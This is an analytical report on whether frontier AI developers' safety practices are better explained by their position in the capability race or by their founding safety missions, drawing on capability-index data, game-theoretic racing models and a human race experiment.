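# Whether a frontier AI developer's place in the race explains its safety practice better than its mission

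## What race position is and how it could distort a comparison of AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available. In 2026 they include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI, and several Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. They differ in safety practice, meaning how long they test models before release, how much they publish about the tests, which safeguards they add, and whether they accept rules that could require them to wait.

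Some of these companies began with the stated purpose of making AI development safe, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. When such a company is more careful than its rivals, its mission is the natural explanation, but its place in the race could also explain it. A company with a comfortable lead can spend an extra month on testing and still have the best model, while a company that trails may feel it does not have the time. Care that comes from a lead should last about as long as the lead does, and the lead may be short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that the median time a model has stayed on top since early 2024 is about seven weeks.

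Race position means how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals at a given date, on a stated measure. The definition includes both the date and the measure because the order of developers changes with either. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at that date. A fast follower is close enough behind to catch up within months. The lead is the gap between the first and second developers, measured in index points or months.

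In this report, a company has a founding mission only if it said at its founding that its purpose was to make AI development safe. Safety practice is what a developer does about risk: testing, safeguards, disclosure, delays and binding rules. A rule that forces the company to postpone a launch counts as safety practice, but a chief executive's essay about the dangers of AI does not.

### An invented example

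Suppose a researcher grades the safety practice of eight developers from 0 to 100. Only four have a founding safety mission. She grades the developers on different dates, so several could have been the leader when graded. All the numbers are invented.

| | Leader when graded | Follower when graded |
|---|---|---|
| Founding safety mission | 70 (three firms) | 45 (one firm) |
| No such mission | 68 (one firm) | 43 (three firms) |

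The mission firms average (3 × 70 + 45) / 4 = 63.75, and the others average (68 + 3 × 43) / 4 = 49.25. The gap of 14.5 points overstates the effect of mission, because a mission firm scores only 2 points more than another firm in the same position, whether both lead or both follow. The remaining 12.5 points arise because three quarters of the mission firms lead and only one quarter of the others do. Leading adds 25 points in this imaginary industry, with or without a mission, and the shares of leaders differ by half, which gives 25 / 2 = 12.5.

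In symbols, let *m* be the difference a mission makes at a given position, *p* the difference between leading and following, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ the shares of mission firms and other firms that lead. Then

gap = *m* + *p* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) = 2 + 25 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 14.5.

The formula assumes that a mission has the same effect on leaders and followers. If a mission has an effect only when a firm is behind, the researcher has to report separate values of *m* for leaders and followers.

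The same mechanism can hide a real effect. Suppose one mission firm in four leads, as do three of the four others, with every score in the table unchanged. The gap becomes 2 − 12.5 = −10.5. Mission firms look a good deal worse, although each still scores 2 points above a comparable rival. So a finding that a safety-minded company scores no better than the rest would not show that its mission has no effect, just as a gap of 14.5 points would not show that its mission works.

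### Confounder, mediator or rival explanation

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates or hides a link between them. A mediator is a factor through which a cause has part of its effect. Race position could be either, and the table above would look the same in both cases, but it would support very different conclusions.

Anthropic's founders stated their mission in 2021, and Anthropic first had the top model on Epoch's index in February 2024. That lead cannot have caused the mission, which rules out the simplest version of confounding. Strict confounding would therefore require an earlier factor that shaped both the mission and the later race position.

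Founders' skill could plausibly influence both a company's race position and its mission. People who have trained large models at one company know how to do it again at another, and they were also best placed to see any reasons to worry about it. If they leave and start a company, their skill may put it near the front of the race and their worries may give it a safety mission, without the position or the mission having caused the other.

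The date of entry could similarly distort the comparison, though the direction is harder to tell. An early entrant has had longer to build a lead, and it recruited when the field had little money and people joined for other reasons. A late entrant starts behind and needs to distinguish itself from the incumbents, which a safety mission may help it do.

Position can also come before brand if a study looks at a firm's present brand. A company with the second-best model might market itself as trustworthy because it cannot claim the top score. A leader that expects regulation might present itself as the responsible one. In both cases position shapes the brand and may also shape safety practice, which is confounding in the strict sense. A researcher can avoid this problem by sorting companies by what they stated at their founding rather than by their current websites.

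A safety mission may also help put a company ahead in the race, by attracting researchers who would not work elsewhere or corporate customers who want a cautious supplier. Being ahead then allows the company to test for longer. In that case race position is a mediator, and a good part of the 12.5 points is an indirect effect of the mission. A researcher who compares only firms at the same position leaves that effect out.

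People who raise the objection in conversation usually mean something looser than confounding. They mean that a company is careful because it is ahead, however it got there, and would stop being careful if it fell behind. This rival explanation doesn't require a common cause. It predicts that a company that keeps its founding mission but loses its lead should become less careful, and that a company without a mission that takes the lead should become more careful. Founding missions stay fixed while positions change, so researchers can at least look for such cases.

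### Ways to measure race position

To look, one needs a measure. The most convenient one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score per model that Epoch AI combines from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. As Epoch AI explains the method, each benchmark gets a logistic curve. A model with capability *C* should score about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

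on a benchmark of difficulty *d* and steepness *a*. Epoch estimates these quantities jointly, from the pattern of which models did well on which tests, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, at 150. For a sense of what a point is worth: when Epoch launched the index, 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, on a measure by the evaluation group METR.

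The index has weaknesses that matter for ranking firms. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low despite excelling at its specialty. Epoch also re-estimates all scores as new results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if the model hasn't changed.

A company considering a delay presumably wants to know how long a rival would need to catch up, which index points don't measure. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap in points by that rate converts it into months. The table applies this conversion to Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, using each developer's highest-scoring model.

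| Developer | Best scored model | ECI | Months behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

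The lags in months are less exact than they look. Another way to measure them is to find when the frontier first passed a follower's current score. OpenAI passed Google's 157.1 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, which would put Google six months behind instead of 4.6. The discrepancy is larger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the closed frontier by 8 points and by four months on average. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. A claim that a company is "four months behind" should therefore include the conversion method.

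The ranks in the lower part of the table are also uncertain. The developers from third to eighth place are within 2.2 points of each other, and Epoch's 90% intervals for these models are about 3 to 5 points wide. Other measures rank them very differently. In the first week of September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, ranked Meta third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta was eighth on Epoch's data from the same week. The two lists may not have covered exactly the same models, but a researcher who defined a fast follower as the developer in third place would choose Meta using Artificial Analysis's list and Moonshot using Epoch's.

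Even the order of the top two depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. Software engineering is a large market for these models, so a manager at OpenAI could have seen these scores and felt either ahead or behind.

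The disagreement continued in November 2026, after both companies had replaced their flagships. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed the new Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields including chip design, law and biology. Fable 5.2 kept its lead on Artificial Analysis only at its maximum effort setting, as thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*; one step lower, it was level with its rivals at 62.

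A company can be ahead on cost as well as capability. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 equally on its main index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. A capability ranking would treat them as tied, although Fable's higher cost probably put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage.

Ranking developers by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, gives yet another order. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in July 2025 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 a month later. Grok 4 used more than seven times the compute but scored lower, 147 against 150. DeepSeek's V4 Pro practically matched GPT-5's score in April 2026 with about a seventh of its compute. Epoch labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, though only a very large error would reverse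 their order. Compute is better evidence of what a company could do next than of its current position.

Revenue and user numbers bear more directly on the argument that leaders have more room for caution. Revenue funds a delay, and a company that delays risks losing users. Neither necessarily tracks capability. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising and would easily survive a late model, whatever their rank. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business of that size. The company that ranks first on the ECI can therefore also be the one least able to afford a delay.

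The right measure of race position depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a lead gives a developer more time, a study should measure the lead in months and the developer's finances. To test whether followers cut corners to catch up, it should measure how far they are behind the rival's latest release, perhaps only in the product line where the two compete. A study that picks a measure because the data are easy to download tests one of these claims, but its author may not notice which.

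### Who has led since GPT-4

The ECI has faults, but it is the only one of these measures with a dated record that goes back to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The first ten rows below are derived from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. A firm's time in first place runs from the release that put it there to the release that put another firm ahead.

| From | Leading developer | Model that took first place | Time in first place |
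|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 days |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 days |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 days |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 days |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 days |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
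| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | about 12 weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 23 October 2026 (reading) | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | |
| after 17 November 2026 (reading) | apparently Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | |

For the October reading, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave 169 to both Opus 5.5 and Astra, 168 to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was then 3 points behind, or two and a half months at the usual rate, after trailing by much more in the summer. The November reading is vaguer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including "the two that top our ECI", which the title suggests are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

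First place passed from one firm to another ten times between March 2023 and September 2026. Press accounts give a higher number. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, for instance, has the lead changing hands 17 times. That is a count of models, and in about half of those cases OpenAI was replacing its own model. The distinction matters for the median too. A top model lasts about seven weeks, but a leading firm lasts longer, because it often succeeds itself: the nine completed periods in the table have a median of 84 days, or twelve weeks. (Epoch's editions differ by a few days on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median is the same either way.)

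Up to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for about 80% of the time, Anthropic for 16% and Google DeepMind for 3%. These shares play the role of *s*₁ and *s*₀ in the invented example, and the direction of the distortion depends on how OpenAI is classified. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, with safety among its founders' concerns. If that counts as a founding safety mission, mission firms have led for 97% of the period, so mission and position are very hard to separate, and race position would tend to create an apparent mission effect. If only Anthropic counts, mission firms have mostly been followers, and race position would tend to hide a mission effect.

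Several of these changes at the top involved very small differences in score. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by 0.8 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate and well inside the margin of error. ProPakistani reported the scores at the time as 161 to 160. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used for its early July analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again in the re-estimated scores. Someone comparing the two companies' safety practice that summer could have cited Epoch to call either one the leader.

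Epoch counts every increase as a change at the top and notes that counting only statistically significant increases would lengthen several of the leads. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced Epoch's newer statistical model, which gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between two AI models. A researcher could use these comparisons to label a firm "leader" only when it is probably ahead, and "level" otherwise. "Level" seems the more accurate label for Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026.

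### Public, private and believed position

The chronology covers publicly available models. Developers finish models some time before they release them, and a company's private position includes those unreleased models. On 7 November 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) described how a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but this may or may not have been the same model.

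Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October. Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart, while Google's best recent public model until then, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. A public ranking therefore understated Google's position by 9 points, or nearly eight months of progress, during those two weeks and for however long Google had been using Argon internally before them.

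In the spring of 2026 the public ranking may have put the wrong firm first, at least for cybersecurity. OpenAI led the ECI with GPT-5.5 Pro from 23 April. That same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using the model before its public release. Epoch's July data list an early version of the model but give it no general score. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mantell and Stewart put Mythos Preview at 165 and GPT-5.5 at 162, but they warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

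The Mythos case raises a problem beyond bad data, because safety practice may itself affect public rank. If Anthropic limited the model to a small group out of caution, the decision lowered the company's public rank. A researcher who explains safety practice by public rank would then have cause and effect reversed, and would record Anthropic as a well-behaved follower when it may be a leader. Companies also hold models back for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity, so the researcher cannot assume that Anthropic acted out of caution.

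Some models are also now neither fully public nor fully private. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and available only to verified organisations. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A ranking limited to models that anyone can buy omits these products, and including them requires results from people with special access.

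Whether executives decide to test for another month depends on the position they believe they hold, which can differ from both their public and their private position. They know their own unreleased models but can only guess at their rivals'. Suppose two companies' latest releases both score 160, and each has an unreleased model at 165. If each compares its own 165 with the other's 160, both will believe they lead by 5 points, although they are level, and they may relax. If each suspects the other of hiding a model at 170, both will believe they are behind and may be frightened.

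Public statements are poor evidence of these beliefs, since companies choose their comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it announced a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had run Astra on a lower effort setting than the one it chose for Fable, and the two scores did not cover the same number of tasks. The comparison gives customers some information about price, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's leadership believed it was ahead. Internal emails, testimony and the accounts of former employees would be better evidence, though they tend to become public late and incompletely.

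Errors of this kind can undo the whole correction for race position. In the invented example, suppose one of the three leading mission firms holds back its best model, so the public index ranks it as a follower, and one of the three followers without a mission looks like a leader because it tuned its model to the benchmarks. Among the firms the researcher classes as leaders, those with a mission average 70 and the others (68 + 43) / 2 = 55.5. Among those she classes as followers, the mission firms average (70 + 45) / 2 = 57.5 and the others 43. The gap is 14.5 points in both groups, the same as before she adjusted for anything, although the true effect of a mission is 2 points.

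## The view that leaders can afford caution and followers cut corners

Correcting for race position is useful only if position changes how developers handle risk. The simplest argument that it does is that a leader can delay a release for testing and still be first, while a follower that delays falls further behind. Their behaviour could therefore differ even if both cared equally about accidents.

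In the formula from the invented example, supporters of this view expect *p*, the difference between leading and following, to be large. They expect *m*, the difference a mission makes at a given position, to be close to zero.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding a unit of safety lowers the score as much as losing a unit of capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

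The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the best team's lead over the second. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). So overtaking pays when

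*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ / *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The game has other equilibria with a less careful leader, but in those the second team sets its safety so low that it would be worse off if it won. Teams in third place and below have no influence, because they would have to cut even more safety to win.

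With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it gives way and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could get 0.25 by giving way or almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. Halving the lead to 0.1 halves the leader's safety level to 0.2.

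Armstrong and colleagues don't report the second team's safety level, since that team never builds its AI, but by the same reasoning it must be *s* − Δ. If it were higher, the leader could add precautions and still win. The table shows both teams' safety levels for enmity of 0.5.

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Second team's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
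| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

This model is a clear statement of the view that position matters rather than mission. All the teams have the same preferences, yet the leader is safer than the second team in every row. The enmity in the derivation is the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake. A leader with an admirable mission would therefore have to choose the same safety level as any other leader with the same lead and the same rival.

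But a team's safety in this model depends on the size of the gap as well as its rank. A leader with a lead of 0.1 is as careful as a second team that trails by 0.2. A second team becomes more careful as it falls further behind, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that followers cut corners. Both teams are more careful when the race is less close, which supports the view that a close race reduces safety at every position at least as much as it supports this one.

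### The effect of knowing one's position

The model also has two versions in which teams know less. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', its safety level is *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose a safety level of *μ* / (*en*), capped at 1, where *μ* is the highest capability a team could have. For two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, a maximum of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the results are as follows.

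| What the teams know | Safety of the stronger team | Safety of the weaker team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Their own capability | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the leader is no safer than the follower, because position can affect safety only when teams know something about it. In the second row, each team responds to its own capability, so a weak team is careless even if every other team is weaker, because it doesn't know that.

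AI developers are probably between the second and third rows. They know their own unreleased models and can test their rivals' released ones. A public index that ranks them every month moves them closer to the third row, where both teams in the example are less careful. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always the safest condition, but that the rest of the ordering can change. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, teams that know all capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

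The model describes a single race with a single winner. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken first place from each other several times and can expect to race again within months, so losing one round hurts them less than losing hurts a team in the model. Either company also suffers if its product causes an accident while it is in second place, whereas in the model a loser's precautions have no consequences.

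### Why a trailing firm may prefer to gamble

Economists who study research races have a different reason to expect risk-taking from followers. For example, a firm might earn 96 million dollars a year if it is a year ahead, 90 if it is six months ahead, 50 if it is level, 10 if it is six months behind and 4 if it is a year behind. A risky research project would move it six months forward or six months back, with equal probability. A firm that is six months behind can expect (50 + 4) / 2 = 27 million if it takes the gamble, compared with 10 million if it doesn't. A firm that is six months ahead can expect (96 + 50) / 2 = 73 million, compared with 90 million. So the follower should gamble and the leader should not, even though the project on average moves neither of them forward.

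The example depends on profits that flatten out at both ends, so that a follower has little to lose and a leader has little to gain. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, proved a general result of this kind. Their two players can change how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average direction. Players who are patient enough play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, so a narrow leader may behave like a follower. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* has a similar result for a two-stage race, in which the leader also invests more.

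A follower may even accept a gamble with worse odds. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. The follower can only catch up by doing something different, so it often takes the less promising line, while the leader tries to copy whatever the follower does. The result requires the two lines to be almost equally promising, because if one is much better, both firms take it. It also requires that there be only two firms, and frontier AI has more. Cabral compares the situation to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can simply copy its opponent's moves but has a much harder problem in a larger fleet.

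Some followers should leave the race rather than gamble. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models a race in which a follower competes hard if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. If the leader can make sure of staying in front, the follower drops out, even if it still has a decent chance of winning. If AI races work like this, fast followers should do most of the corner-cutting, and a company that is hopelessly behind should specialise or give up.

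Sport gives reasons both to believe and to doubt that followers take desperate risks. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* recounts how the coach of the Boston Bruins, a goal down with a minute to play in 1931, replaced his goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. The tactic failed that day, though teams have used it ever since. But people often avoid a risk of immediate failure even when taking it would improve their chances. An executive who fears that one bad accident would end the company may therefore be more careful than the odds justify.

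Organisation scholars reach a similar conclusion without assuming that firms calculate so well. In performance-feedback theory, which builds on work by Richard Cyert and James March in the 1960s, managers judge their results against an aspiration level based on the firm's own past and on firms they regard as peers. They look for things to change and accept more risk when results fall short of that level, and otherwise mostly leave things alone. The level need not be first place, so a developer in eighth place might be content if it was twelfth a year earlier, while one in second might treat its rank as a crisis. A study based on this theory would therefore need data on what each company was aiming for as well as where it stood.

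None of this work is about safety. A follower can gamble on an unusual training method and still test the resulting model for months. To conclude that followers cut corners, one must also assume that skipping tests is the sort of gamble they like, because it usually saves some weeks and only occasionally ends in an accident. This is plausible for a company with few customers and little reputation to lose. It is less plausible if the follower is small and the leader is rich, since the same accident might bankrupt the follower but only embarrass the leader.

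### Evolutionary models

In a third group of models, players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs. In each round a player can be Safe, which reduces its earnings, or Unsafe, which doesn't and is faster by a factor *v* > 1. Players earn a little in every round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe players may lose everything they have earned in a setback, and the probability of this rises in proportion to their share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum *r*. An Unsafe player may also get caught and earn nothing in that round. Some players are always Safe and some always Unsafe. The rest start Safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

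In a short race, where the final prize matters much more than the income along the way, two thresholds govern the outcome:

- Players as a group do better if everyone is Safe when *r* > 1 − 1/*v*.
- Safe behaviour spreads through the population only when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If Unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off being Safe, but Unsafe behaviour takes over because Unsafe players win races and others imitate them. Below 33%, the players themselves are better off with Unsafe development. In a long race, the final prize is too distant to matter much, so safe strategies win at some risk levels where they would lose in a short race, such as 60%.

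These results show how a whole industry could become careless, but they don't show that followers would be more careless than leaders. No strategy in the model depends on who is ahead, and the players who copy their opponent do so whether they are winning or losing.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave players unequal numbers of rivals. In short races, the players with the most rivals tended to be safer, and making a few of them permanently Safe led others to become safer too. In long races, the players with the most rivals tended towards Unsafe. These players are not equivalent to leaders, because they compete in more races than others but are not necessarily ahead in any of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of rivals, the results were roughly the same as when all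 players were equal. That suggests the effect came from the larger total income of players with more rivals, which is closer to the financial resources of Google or Meta than to a lead in capability.

### An experiment with human players

The theories above disagree about what drives risk-taking, so experiments on how people behave are useful. Earlier experiments on contests found that people often take more risk when they have a low chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize, but few involved a repeated technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran such a race with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

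Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end got 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Throughout the race, each player could see the other's moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

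Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback, which would cost the player all the points from the race. The risk was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It applied only to players who won or tied. The expected earnings for players who never change their strategy are as follows.

| Player's strategy, rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
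|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Playing Unsafe earns more than playing Safe in all three groups if the rival plays Unsafe, but only in the 10% group if the rival plays Safe. In the 90% group, the gain against an Unsafe rival is only 1.4 points, or about three pence.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They had expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They had also expected participants' risk tolerance, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, and it did not. They added the 10% group later, after participants did not behave as their original model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the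 time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the fact and is more likely to find accidental ones. In one regression, each additional step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the first regression's coefficients gives the effect in the other situations.

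| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of one more step ahead on the log-odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. The effect of position depended significantly on the player's own last move (*p* = 0.011). A simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position gives +0.106, which is just short of significance and has the opposite sign from what the title implies. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a generous summary, because falling behind went with Unsafe play mainly among people who had been playing Safe.

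The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than position did. When the players were level and the player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80% (*p* = 0.002), and the effect appeared in every version of the main analysis. It was weaker in the preregistered regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs (*p* = 0.057). Some pairs may have contained two people who liked Unsafe, which would look like imitation. A player's first move, made before anyone was ahead, also predicted later moves to some extent. If it reflects a lasting disposition, it is the nearest thing in the experiment to a founding mission, but the evidence that it matters is about as weak as the evidence that position does.

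Together, these predictors left most of the variation between individual decisions unexplained. The researchers also warn against reading the effects as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

Race winners played Unsafe more often on average than losers, but the rules guarantee this, so it doesn't contradict the idea that leaders are careful. An Unsafe move gains half a step more than a Safe one and both players have the same number of rounds, so the player in front at the end must have made more Unsafe moves. For example, in a nine-round race, Ann might play Unsafe five times and then Safe four times, while Ben plays Safe five times and then Unsafe four times. Ann wins by 11.5 steps to 11, even though she eased off once she had a good lead and Ben took risks once he was well behind.

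The same arithmetic limits what the experiment can show about AI developers. In this game a player can get ahead only by cutting corners, so people who like cutting corners are overrepresented among the leaders. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader is ahead because it is more capable. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that help players get ahead.

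The setback rule is a second problem, because a player too far behind to catch up can choose Unsafe, earn more in each round and run no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found in their evolutionary model of the game that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, this strategy keeps a player half a step behind for the whole race and not exposed to the setback. Real followers don't have this protection, because a fifth-place developer's model can cause an accident too. Their evolutionary model also reproduces the differences between the three risk groups without any strategy that depends on position.

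### From volunteers to companies

An obvious objection to applying this result to AI companies is that it comes from 338 people playing for a few pounds. They decided alone and anonymously in about twenty minutes. Their Unsafe moves left the rival with fewer points and perhaps without the prize, but only the player who made the move risked a setback. A company has safety staff who can object, resign or talk to the press, customers and regulators who remember its conduct, and investors who may push for an early release. Much of the harm from a bad model would also fall on people outside the company. Some of these differences should make companies more careful than the volunteers and others less careful, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect of position is in the AI industry, or even its direction.

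The objection is weaker against the theory. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Cabral assume that players calculate their interests and look ahead. That assumption probably fits a company with a strategy department better than a volunteer on a website. The case for this view therefore rests more on the argument about incentives than on the experiment, and researchers can check that argument's implications against what real developers do.

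If this view is right, the same developer should test for longer and disclose more when it believes it is ahead than when it believes it has fallen behind, whatever its founders intended. The size of the lead should also matter. A three-week lead, such as the one Claude Fable 5 had on Epoch's index in June 2026, allows at most about three weeks of extra testing. Developers that are level should be about equally careful. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in the summer and autumn of 2026, so a lasting difference between their safety practices in those months would count against the view.

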